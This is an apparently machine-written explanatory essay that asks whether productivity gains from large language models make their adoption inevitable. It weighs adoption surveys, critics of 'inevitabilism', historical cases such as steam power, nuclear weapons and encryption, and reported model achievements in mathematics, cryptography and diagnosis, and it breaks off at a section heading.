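# Are the productivity gains from large language models large enough to make their adoption inevitable?

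## What would make the adoption of large language models inevitable?

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes, answers questions and produces computer code. The best-known LLM product is OpenAI's ChatGPT. An agent is an LLM set up to carry out a task over many steps by itself, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug looks for the faulty file, changes it, runs the program and tries again if the program still fails.

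Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many executives and commentators have said that everyone will have to use large language models (LLMs), because people and firms that refuse will fall behind. This is a claim about productivity, or output per unit of input, usually per hour of work. If LLMs raise productivity enough, the argument goes, refusing them will be like refusing electricity, and few who refuse will stay in business. Adoption, meaning regular use in real work rather than a trial, would then be inevitable in the modest sense that it would very likely spread widely whatever any single person, firm or government chose.

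### How widely people and firms use them

ChatGPT alone has about 1.2 billion weekly users, and roughly one in twelve pays for it, according to company figures reported by Faisal in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). In the United States, the share of adults who used generative AI (language models and other programs that produce text, images or sound) outside work rose from 36% in August 2024 to 50% in November 2025. The share of workers who used it at work rose from 33% to 41% over the same period, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). Use at work grew fastest in the last quarter covered, according to Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), so the current figure is probably higher.

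Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares three. In a McKinsey survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. Ramp, which handles other companies' spending, found that 55.9% of the US businesses in its data paid for AI products in September 2026. The US Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks, and 19.8% had done so in the spring. That share had reached 24.6% by early October, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

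These numbers are compatible because they measure different things. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Ramp's data omit free tools and don't show whether anyone uses the subscriptions a company pays for. The Census figure is the best guide to the typical firm but a poor guide to the typical worker, because big firms use AI more. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) calculated that, on recent averages, about 41% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% of those with fewer than 50. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment.

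British adoption has grown quickly from a similar base. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Adoption Research*, a telephone survey commissioned in early 2025, found that 16% of businesses used AI. A year later the share was 32%, according to Ingham's *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (2026). Most adopters use AI only in limited ways. The law firm CMS, summarising separate official data, reports that adopters use an average of 1.6 AI tools and that only 10% use AI extensively across their operations. Big companies are further ahead with agents. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue reported scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

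Nearly all of these surveys measure the use of AI, which is a wider category than LLMs. In the 2025 British survey, 85% of the businesses using AI used it to process or generate language, so AI use and LLM use nearly coincided. In CMS, however, 18% of firms used LLMs and 35% used AI of any kind. The two results are hard to reconcile, and treating AI adoption as LLM adoption probably overstates LLM adoption by some margin.

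### Four claims in one word

People who call LLMs inevitable may mean that someone was bound to invent them, that they will stay available, that most people will end up using them, or that nobody can realistically refuse them. Speakers often switch between these claims, but evidence for one does not establish the others.

Large language models already exist, and whether they had to be invented when they were makes no difference to a firm deciding what to do next year. Their continued availability is almost certain. Several companies have published the weights of capable models, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can keep running it even if the company that made it closes. A government could make new models rarer or more expensive, but it would struggle to recall files that people around the world have already copied.

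Usage figures are direct evidence of whether most people will use LLMs. Half of American adults already do, which is close to "most". Usage among American firms is still far from a majority, but it rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in under a year while the Census question stayed the same. Later figures may be harder to compare with these. Willison found that, because of an executive order, the Census Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" instead of AI since 19 October 2026.

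The claim that nobody can do without the models has to be tested by comparing those who use them with those who do not. High usage is not enough to support it, because people may use a chatbot because it is free, and firms may use one because it came with their office software. The economist Nathan Goldschlag distinguishes a business whose workers need AI to make what customers pay for from a business that has merely automated its customer service. Both "use AI", but only the first would be in trouble without it. Census data suggest that a good deal of business use was outside firms' main work. In late 2025, about 10% of firms used AI in producing goods or services, but the figure rose to about 18% when the Bureau broadened the question to any business function, as Tabarrok recounted in *AI and Employment* (2026).

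Reported returns lag even further behind reported use. Only 37% of McKinsey's respondents credited AI with any improvement in operating profit. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, found that 69% of firms used AI, while nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment or productivity. These findings do not refute the claim that those who refuse the technology will fall too far behind, because its advocates are usually talking about the future. The start-up Mechanize, for example, has argued that nobody can hold back a technology that gives its adopters an overwhelming advantage. But the findings do show that adoption figures alone do not prove such an advantage.

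A belief that LLMs give firms an advantage can lead to adoption even if the advantage doesn't exist. Alongside the 2025 British survey, researchers held long interviews with 100 businesses. Many adopters said their main reason was to stay competitive. They thought that most businesses already used AI, when 16% did, and that they would be "falling behind" without it. Most of the interviewed businesses that neither used AI nor planned to still regarded its adoption in their industry as inevitable. A hundred interviews cannot establish how common these beliefs are, but they do show how adoption can spread. A firm that adopts because it believes its rivals have then gives its rivals a reason to do the same. Most firms could end up using LLMs even if none of them would have lost much by refusing.

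### Inevitability as a way of framing a debate

Several critics think that calling the adoption of large language models inevitable shapes the debate before anyone looks at evidence. Tom Renner's blog post *The sound of inevitability* (2025) begins with a friend who won debating competitions with one trick, making the other side argue on his terms. Renner takes the term "inevitabilism" from *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, Shoshana Zuboff's book about companies that profit from collecting data on people's behaviour and predicting it. Inevitabilists claim that a certain future is coming, so the only sensible response is to prepare for it, and anyone who expects something else is "ignoring reality". Renner's examples include the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who called AI "the new electricity", and Ginni Rometty, a former head of IBM, who said that "those who use AI will replace those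 who don't". Renner complains that such remarks replace the question of whether people want this future with the question of how they will adapt to it.

This seems right as a description of the rhetoric, but it is limited as an argument about the future. Renner hardly tries to make that argument, saying only that he is not convinced LLMs are the future. Of the remarks he quotes, Ng's comparison is too loose to test, but Rometty's could be tested by checking whether users displace non-users.

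In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (2024), the philosopher Nir Eisikovits found the same argument for AI's inevitability in business, universities, science and defence. He traced it to technological determinism, the belief that innovations are unstoppable once people start working on them. His counterexample is the smartphone, which had also come to seem a fact of life until school districts across the United States began to ban it from classrooms. The example supports the idea that people can revise a technology's place in their lives. It is weaker evidence that they can refuse a technology altogether, because the schools restricted phones in only one setting and phones remained common everywhere else. His economic evidence is a July 2024 press report that AI had so far had almost no economic impact, which predates several generations of models.

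In *Is "AI" Inevitable?*, the nuclear physicist Ron Belmont (2026) sets aside whether history is fixed and charitably reads "inevitable" as "very likely to happen based on the current information we have", which makes the claim an ordinary forecast. He attributes this forecast to companies that stand to gain from it, having spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the technology, helped by journalists who repeat what the companies' executives tell them. He points out that the same industry promoted the metaverse, a virtual world on which, by his figures, Meta spent about $100 billion for less than $20 billion in revenue. It also promoted cryptocurrency, which fewer than 3% of Americans have ever used to make a payment.

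A seller's motive does not make a claim false. The people who sold electric light and telephones had the same motive, and they were right. But the motive does remove most of the claim's value as evidence. If executives call their products the future whether or not the products later succeed, a listener learns little from the claim and has to look at the products instead. Half of American adults were using generative AI within three years of ChatGPT's release. Cryptocurrency payments never came near that, which counts against Belmont's comparison. Belmont also expects an AI bubble to burst as the dot-com bubble did. He may be right, but the internet outlived the dot-com crash, and a similar crash would do more harm to investors than to the use of LLMs.

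His last point does not depend on any forecast. He argues that something very likely may still be bad, and that people may still have reason to oppose it, as with nuclear weapons. This is compatible with inevitability in the modest sense that no single person, firm or government can prevent adoption. A large movement, or an agreement among governments, might be able to prevent it.

An essay in The Convivial Society, a newsletter on technology and culture, raises a sharper objection: some of the people who profess to find AI inevitable seem bent on using their power and wealth to impose it. Such effort would seem unnecessary if the technology were going to win anyway. AI companies push partly because they are competing with one another, just as car makers still advertise a century after cars displaced horses. But that does not explain why an employer with no AI to sell would order its staff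 to use it. The employer may have seen real gains, or may simply have heard that everyone else is doing it. Determining which requires evidence on the gains.

### Three tests

The claim therefore needs tests that it could fail. One is whether LLMs outperform the best practitioners in a field. The result would favor the models if one of them, working alone or nearly so, beat these practitioners at tasks from their actual jobs, and the judges did not know who did what. Wins on exam questions, or on tasks that the model's developer picked, would count for less. The result would count against the models if the best people kept winning, or if a model won only after an expert had corrected its work.

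Outperforming people is neither necessary nor sufficient for wide adoption. Many people use translation software that is worse than a good translator, because they would never have hired a translator. Chess programs have been stronger than any human player for about two decades, yet people still fill the tournaments because the audience wants to watch people play. In ordinary work, a model may excel at a step that was never slowing the work down. Outperformance matters mainly because it is one way to get ahead of rivals.

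The most important test is whether adopters gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead in cost, speed or quality so large that rivals must adopt the technology or lose their place in the market. To show this, researchers would have to find that firms that refused the models were losing customers or contracts to adopters because of the models, not because they were weaker to begin with. If firms that refused were still earning ordinary profits several years after their competitors had adopted, that would count against a decisive advantage. So would a lead of a few per cent, which differences in management or reputation could easily outweigh.

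The claim that nobody can refuse LLMs without serious loss depends on this test, because the two are almost equivalent. The claim that most people will use LLMs does not, because free tools and bundled software could lead to widespread use without giving users any advantage. Among firms that compete on price, a decisive advantage is nearly enough to make adoption inevitable, since no firm can hold out alone for long. It matters less where buyers want to deal with a person. Some of the British businesses without plans to use AI, especially creative firms and those that deal a lot with customers, feared that it would remove the uniqueness or personal contact their customers valued. An advantage over rivals also does not have to make anyone richer overall. In a positional contest, where rivals compete for a fixed prize, one side's gain is another's loss, and both sides may feel forced to adopt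 a tool that does not enlarge the prize.

For adoption to be inevitable, the value of the work that the model does must also exceed its full cost, including the subscription or computing and the hours that staff spend checking output and repairing mistakes. Adoption must also withstand objections from legislators, customers, unions or the employees who are meant to use the tool. It could do so if bans and boycotts collapse or affect only a few fields, but not if restrictions last and the people who obey them do not lose out. In the 2025 British survey, the most common barriers to adoption were the lack of an identified need and limited skills. But 80% of the businesses that faced ethical concerns rated them as a significant barrier, as did 76% of those that faced high costs, which suggests that resistance is not marginal.

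Large language models must overcome cost and resistance to achieve lasting, widespread adoption, though investors can hide a bad result for years by funding sales below cost. Overcoming both is far from sufficient, since many cheap, legal tools go unused. If the models also had a decisive advantage, refusing to use them would become unaffordable, even if the best people could still outperform them. Whether adoption is inevitable may well differ by trade. In the 2025 survey, 43% of British information and communication businesses used AI, while around nine in ten businesses in construction, transport and hospitality neither used it nor planned to.

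### What studies can measure

Much of the evidence on these tests concerns task-level gains, meaning the time saved or quality added on one piece of work, such as writing a report or a function in a program. These gains can fail to produce similar gains in final output, which is what reaches users or customers, such as the released software. A programmer might write a function in one hour instead of two, but customers do not benefit until colleagues have reviewed, tested and released the program. If those steps take as long as before, the program may be released hardly any sooner.

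The cleanest way to measure a productivity gain is a randomized controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign people or tasks to work with or without the tool, so they can attribute any difference to it. But many trials are short and narrow, and the models they test are often out of date by publication. Observational studies compare adopters with non-adopters, or the same workers before and after adoption. They can follow real output for years, but adopters tend to differ from non-adopters from the start. American firms with at least 250 employees use AI nearly twice as often as firms with fewer than 50, so a simple comparison of users with non-users is partly a comparison of big firms with small ones.

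Surveys can reach thousands of firms cheaply, but they record what respondents believe, and the answers depend on the question. In the 2025 British survey, 75% of the businesses using AI reported improved workforce productivity in answer to one question, but 56% said in answer to another that their employees' overall productivity had risen since they adopted AI. Most of the businesses using AI (77%) had seen no change in revenue.

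## Does history show that powerful technologies cannot be refused?

Large language models have been in wide use for only about four years, so people who think nobody can refuse them often argue from older technologies. The fullest recent argument of this kind is *The future of AI is already written* by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate every job in the economy. It compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can only delay the water's arrival at the bottom. The essay ends with an invitation to software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize, so the founders benefit if readers believe it.

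### The argument from Mechanize

The argument that powerful technologies cannot be refused starts with how they are invented. Every technology depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on lens grinding, and once the prerequisites exist, somebody usually takes the next step soon, and often several people do. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in LLMs. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

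When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigated farms, street grids, currency, tax officials and a standing army, as the Spanish did, even though the two populations had been separated for more than 10,000 years. If inventions depended on the accidents of a culture, the two societies should have developed very different ones. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, and that societies discover that solution rather than choose it.

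Barnett and colleagues argue that whether a technology can be refused depends on whether it has good substitutes. A country can give up nuclear power because coal, gas and hydropower can replace it. Giving up nuclear weapons is harder, because nothing else is nearly as destructive. Governments tried and failed to contain the printing press, strong encryption and British industrial machinery, whose designs smugglers carried abroad. They explain the apparent exception of human cloning by arguing that it would take many decades to give anyone a competitive edge. They conclude that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages".

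They think AI is such a technology, because a machine could in principle perform any task. Someone has to be in the room to use a vacuum cleaner, but a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. A country that did without such machines would soon fall far behind.

Even if Barnett and colleagues are right about invention, it doesn't follow that a technology will be widely adopted. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but their script needed thousands of different characters, and the invention changed China much less than it later changed Europe. Their argument that AI will be adopted depends on AI offering a quick, overwhelming advantage, which they assume rather than show. They are also writing about machines that replace workers entirely. They accept that in the short run AI will only assist people, because its abilities are limited, and a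 tool that assists people may give a much smaller advantage.

### How competition could force adoption

The political scientist Allan Dafoe gives a more careful account of how a technology's advantages can compel people to adopt it. In a 2015 paper he defended a version of technological determinism, which many historians and sociologists had rejected after studying individual inventions closely. They found that the design of the bicycle, for example, was not fixed in advance but came from choices made by people with competing ideas. Dafoe replied that both sides can be right at different scales. Choices matter a lot in one workshop or one decade, but over long periods and across many societies, competition eliminates the ones that work badly.

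Dafoe argues that any group can ignore a new technology, but if one group uses it to become richer or stronger, the others have to copy it or lose resources to that group. He calls this "military-economic adaptationism". In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe, who now works at Google DeepMind, accepted the old saying that technology merely opens a door, but added that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". A technology can spread this way even if nobody likes the result. Dafoe notes that the health and welfare of the median person probably fell after the agricultural revolution, yet farming spread across most of the world.

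This account explains more than the stream metaphor because it implies when people can refuse a technology. They can refuse if rivals cannot take anything from those who hold out, or if the technology does not help with whatever the rivals are competing over. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up adoption, because they fear attack or coercion by better-equipped countries. If so, the pressure to adopt rises and falls with that competition. The same should hold in markets, where the pressure is strongest on firms that compete on price.

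### Nuclear weapons, cloning and encryption

Most governments that considered building nuclear weapons decided against it. These weapons should be the best example for Barnett and colleagues, because they offered an immense military advantage that no other weapon came close to matching, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb only four years after the United States. Yet Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and reports in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that they abandoned the majority. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. Some of the others, including Germany and Japan, rely on American protection as a substitute. Many rich and technically capable countries refused the bomb and kept their independence, though the strongest powers built it.

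Nuclear power offered a much smaller advantage, since a country could get the same electricity in other ways. It spread over decades and then stalled in many places. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 and remains one of the world's largest economies. This fits what Barnett and colleagues say about substitutes, but people can also create a substitute. Luke Drago's essay *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize published by the Cosmos Institute, gives the example of renewable energy. Governments and investors funded wind and solar power until it was cheap enough to compete with fossil fuels. Drago, who co-founded the start-up Workshop Labs, hopes for something similar in AI, with tools that keep people in work competing against tools that replace them. The energy example shows that this kind of steering is possible but can take a long time, and nobody had to give up electricity in the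 meantime.

Cloning offered a possibly large advantage, but only after a long delay. Scientists announced the first clone of an adult mammal, Dolly the sheep, in 1997. A country could in theory have cloned its best scientists, but it would have waited at least twenty years for the clones to grow up, and it could have trained or recruited other scientists in that time. Every country could therefore refuse cloning without losing much. Barnett and colleagues are right that this is weak evidence about technologies with faster returns. Still, restraint has lasted about a generation, and Barnett and colleagues call that too short to count, which commits them to a claim about the very long run.

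Encryption resembles LLMs in that both are software, which anyone can copy. In the 1990s the US government classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper chip, which would have given officials a back door into private communications. Barnett and colleagues say these efforts collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. Online shops and banks could hardly refuse encryption, because they needed it to protect payments and had no good substitute. Most other people never decided whether to use it, because browser and phone makers built it in. Encryption became nearly universal even though it gave ordinary users no advantage over others. Governments have sometimes done better at containing physical technologies. China kept silk production from spreading westward for centuries, although the trade was lucrative.

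Weapons may be a poor guide to LLMs. In *Engines of Power*, Dafoe and Jeffrey Ding contrast relatively narrow military inventions, such as nuclear weapons, with general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. If LLMs prove as important as their makers expect, they will belong to the second group, which spread differently from nuclear weapons.

### Steam engines and tractors

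James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam did not supply as much power as water in Britain until 1830, according to *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003). Even then, steam engines made up only about 1.5% of the country's capital stock. In the United States, steam overtook water in the 1860s. The water wheel was a good substitute and stayed cheap in many places, while early steam engines burned a great deal of coal, so a mill owner on a good river could refuse steam for a whole career. Watt's engine needed 12.5 pounds of coal to do work that had taken about 30 pounds before him, and high-pressure engines cut this to 5 pounds by the middle of the nineteenth century. Cornish tin mines, where coal was expensive, used high-pressure engines early in the century, but textile mills could not use them profitably until a better boiler appeared in the 1840s.

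Crafts also estimated how much steam added to British growth, partly by multiplying the fall in the cost of steam power by the amount in use and comparing the result with national income. Between 1870 and 1910, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. With 9.66 million horsepower in use by 1910, the saving was about £38 million, or 1.84% of national income, which is 0.05% a year over forty years. The gain was small because steam power was a small part of the economy's costs. Crafts also counted the growing stock of engines and the contribution of the railways, but the total remained modest. Steam added very little before 1830, and Crafts (2004), the published version of the work, put its peak effect about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

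A technology can ruin a particular trade while having only a small effect on national growth. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) describes how the mechanisation of weaving devastated Manchester's hand-loom weavers, many of whom survived in the mid-nineteenth century by working 18 hours a day for collapsing wages. They had to sell their cloth at prices set by the factories. Refusing the power loom was hopeless, but a weaver working at home could not realistically adopt it either, because it was designed for factories. Even in 1870, most of British agriculture and services other than transport used almost no steam. Mechanisation put great pressure on people who sold goods that machines also made, but very little on many others.

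Later general-purpose technologies raised productivity sooner. Crafts estimates that steam took about 80 years to give its main boost to productivity in Britain, and that electricity took about 40 years in the United States. Computers and telecommunications added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever added in Britain. Kishtainy thinks AI could also have its effects sooner than the older technologies did. This is plausible, since a firm can start using an LLM without building anything. But electricity took decades partly because manufacturers had to redesign their factories around it, and a firm may need to reorganise its work around LLMs too.

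Farm tractors were adopted at very different times even within one industry. *The AI revolution is running ahead of the workplace* (Rinehart, 2026) summarises census research by Daniel Gross, which found that tractors spread through the American Wheat Belt in the late 1910s but took another two decades to reach the Corn Belt. Early tractors did a narrow range of jobs, and horses were an adequate substitute for corn farmers until manufacturers offered cheaper, more versatile machines such as the Farmall. Refusing a tractor in 1920 may therefore have been good business. By 1950 it was much harder to farm competitively without one. Many Amish communities can still work their fields with horses because they accept lower output and organise their lives around that choice, which few commercial farmers would do.

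Rinehart thinks AI is now at the stage the early tractor reached in the Wheat Belt, useful only in narrow categories of work until firms adapt. The comparison fits firms whose records and procedures are not ready for AI, but it fits the technology less well, because one LLM already handles programming, translation and legal drafting, while the early tractor suited only certain farms.

### Concorde and chess engines

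Concorde crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, roughly half the time of an ordinary jet. But it burned far more fuel per passenger and made a sonic boom, and the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy the aircraft that year. Only British Airways and Air France flew it regularly, from 1976 until 2003. Their rivals lost very little by refusing it, because most passengers cared more about the fare than about saving four hours.

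Chess engines have a greater advantage over people than almost any machine in office work. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Organisers of human tournaments can still ban engines during games, but professionals have much less freedom to refuse them in preparation, because their opponents use engines to prepare openings and anyone who doesn't starts at a disadvantage. In correspondence chess, whose international federation permits engines, players who refuse them lose to players who use them. The rules of each form of the game therefore determine whether engines are banned or practically compulsory during play.

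Professions and regulators set rules of this kind too, but a chess organiser has an easier job because spectators pay to see human effort. Someone who needs a contract translated mostly wants the translation, and may not care who or what produced it.

### The record of restraint

Maas has collected many more cases in which governments, firms or inventors delayed a technology or gave it up, often when people at the time thought it was inevitable. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned radiological weapons that would have spread "death dust". Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam War era. Soviet officials cancelled OGAS, an early counterpart to the internet. In England, investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas was also compiling a longer list of about 160 candidate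 cases, many of which still needed analysis. The researcher Katja Grace argues more broadly that people pursue only a few of the technologies they could build, and that concerns about safety or ethics have slowed even some valuable ones.

It is hard to say how much this record proves. Some of the abandoned projects were bad ideas, such as nuclear-powered aircraft, which were dangerous, expensive and worse at the job than missiles. Maas suggests that electric cars declined in early twentieth-century America partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but weak batteries seem at least as likely a cause. A list of cases where restraint succeeded also gives no success rate unless someone counts the failures. However, Maas reasonably argues that restraint looks rarer than it was, because technologies that nobody builds tend to be little known, and people who do hear of them tend to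 assume they would never have worked.

Maas does not expect AI to be easy to restrain. Many of the abandoned technologies needed long and uncertain development before there was anything profitable to sell, or depended on a single institution that could cancel them. Neither is true of LLMs, which several companies already sell. Most of the technologies in the record were also abandoned before they were widely used. Societies have given up common products, such as leaded petrol and the CFCs that damaged the ozone layer, but they had workable substitutes by then.

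### Can anyone refute "it would have come anyway"?

Drago mainly objects that Barnett and colleagues change their claim when they meet a counterexample. They first say that technologies appear almost spontaneously once the conditions are right. When they discuss nuclear power and cloning, they limit the claim to technologies with an overwhelming advantage. If they judge which technologies had that advantage by looking at which ones spread, no example could count against the claim.

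Drago's example of the problem is the wheel. Mesoamerican craftsmen put wheels on toys, but nobody in the region used carts. Historians often explain this by the lack of animals to pull them. Drago replies that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them only as pack animals. Wheeled transport came with the Spanish conquest, so the cars in Mexico City today do not show, as a determinist might argue, that the Aztecs would have adopted it by themselves. This history better fits Dafoe's account, in which a society can neglect a useful technology until a stronger society arrives, although carts were not the reason the Spanish won.

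In a later essay, *No True Scotland*, Maas warns against another way of protecting determinism: dismissing counterexamples because the societies were not truly "technological". If people call a society a civilisation only when it has roads, monuments and an army, the fact that all civilisations have them proves nothing. Maas is right, but he also accepts that recent societies similar to our own may teach us more. A firm deciding whether to use LLMs can therefore learn more from English mills than from Aztec roads.

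The broad claim that every important technology would have come anyway is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that not enough time has passed. The narrower claim can be tested if its defenders say beforehand how large the advantage is, how soon it arrives, who the rivals are and by when those who refuse the technology should have suffered. A technology that met those conditions would count against the claim if most competitors did without it and kept their position. Nuclear weapons nearly fit this description. The Tokugawa shoguns' restrictions on firearms, which Maas says lasted about 250 years, are a weaker example. Japan was mostly at peace and largely closed to foreigners, so no rival could exploit its refusal. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan built a modern army within a few decades.

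In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy argues that policy and accident can greatly change the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major ones will probably turn up eventually. AI's history fits this view. Drago notes that Google chose to publish the design behind modern language models, and that OpenAI began as a non-profit funded by donations. Other choices might have delayed ChatGPT by years, but they probably wouldn't have prevented it.

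Whether such a delay counts as refusal depends on the time span that matters for the decision. Barnett and colleagues accept that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, and a delay of forty years hardly matters over centuries. But forty years is about the length of a worker's career, and few firms plan that far ahead. People who say that those who refuse LLMs will fall behind usually mean within the next few years. A delay of several decades would prove them wrong, even if everyone eventually adopted the models.

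### How large and how fast the advantage must be

People could not refuse a technology when it gave their rivals a very large advantage in exactly what they were competing over. Factories undercut hand-loom weavers on the price of cloth. An online bank without encryption could not protect its customers' money, and a grandmaster who prepares without an engine is guessing at positions that an opponent has already checked with one. But people could still refuse a technology with a large advantage when that advantage came slowly, as with cloning, or when customers would not pay for it, as with Concorde.

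These cases do not give an exact threshold, because they are famous examples rather than a representative sample and nobody has measured their advantages on a common scale. Steam gives a rough idea of what is too slow to force adoption. The cost of steam power halved between 1870 and 1910, a fall of about 1.7% a year, so a manufacturer lost little by waiting a few years. If a technology halved a firm's total costs within two years, its competitors would have little time to respond.

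Those who wait to adopt a technology do not always lose out, even when its advantage is large and comes quickly. Mill owners who stayed with water power until the 1840s avoided decades of spending on inefficient engines and could then buy better ones. A firm that puts off using LLMs may likewise get a better and cheaper model later, unless early adopters have by then gained a lead in customers, data or skills that it cannot close.

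## Do language models outperform the best people at their work?

In 2026 language models solved several problems that had defeated the world's leading experts. That November, the best models failed to do everyday tasks at a research organisation to the standard it sets for its employees. A model can outperform the best practitioners on a single well-defined problem and still be unable to do their whole job.

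### Mathematics and cryptography

The most famous of the problems was the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859. Mathematicians can estimate how many prime numbers lie below a given number, and the hypothesis tightly limits how far that estimate can be from the true count. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had found a proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. It is hard to say how far either would have got alone.

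Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which support Lean and its library of mathematics, endorsed the proof the next day. Such speed is possible because reviewers only have to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions behind it. Alpöge also tried to produce a version for people to read, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, 2026). Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but don't understand why. Human experts did, however, make sense of an earlier AI proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and one called its implications "staggering" (Quanta Magazine,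 *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026).

Models had less help in refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of computer science, so this result meets the first test more clearly than the Riemann proof does. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each of *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. Clever algorithms avoid trying all 2ⁿ choices, but the hypothesis held that their worst-case running time must still grow exponentially with *n*. OpenAI's AI refuted this in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic (2026) published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, where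 2^o(n) means that the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of *n* as *n* grows. The company reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

In cryptography, a model working with one researcher found a flaw in HAWK that experts had missed in two years of review. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that would resist quantum computers, and it was not yet in use. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an attack by Claude Mythos Preview that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The model took 60 hours to find it, at a cost of about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, which is good evidence that the attack was sound.

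In September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved another of mathematics' million-dollar prize problems, on the Navier-Stokes equations for the movement of fluids. Rumours about the proof's origins were already circulating among mathematicians, and OpenAI denied all the allegations, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. A computer can check whether a proof is correct, but not who found it. Such announcements also omit the success rate, because companies have little reason to publicise their models' failures. Even so, they show that models can now do some things that no person had managed.

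### Diagnosis and the choice of experiments

Comparing people and models on the same tasks gives a better idea of how often the models do better. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) compares the company's system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

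These are large gaps, and the second matters more for ordinary medicine. But the physicians were generalists, and a hospital would send many of the hardest cases to a specialist. A simulated patient also doesn't leave out a symptom out of embarrassment or need persuading to have a test. The study is evidence that the system diagnoses written cases better than a typical doctor. It provides less evidence about how the system compares with the best doctor for each case, or how well it would do the rest of a doctor's work.

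*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) set a higher bar by comparing Claude Opus 5.5 with the best human attempt on each of eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model and 24 recruited experts designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone so that programming skill would not affect the result. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts. Eight tasks is a small number, but a model that beats the best of the experts on research judgement comes close to meeting the first test.

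Models did worse on other tasks in the same field. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concluded from early evidence that models could not take over AI research. A researcher's job includes finding problems that colleagues will think worth solving, as well as choosing efficient experiments for problems that someone else has set.

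### Epoch's staff tasks

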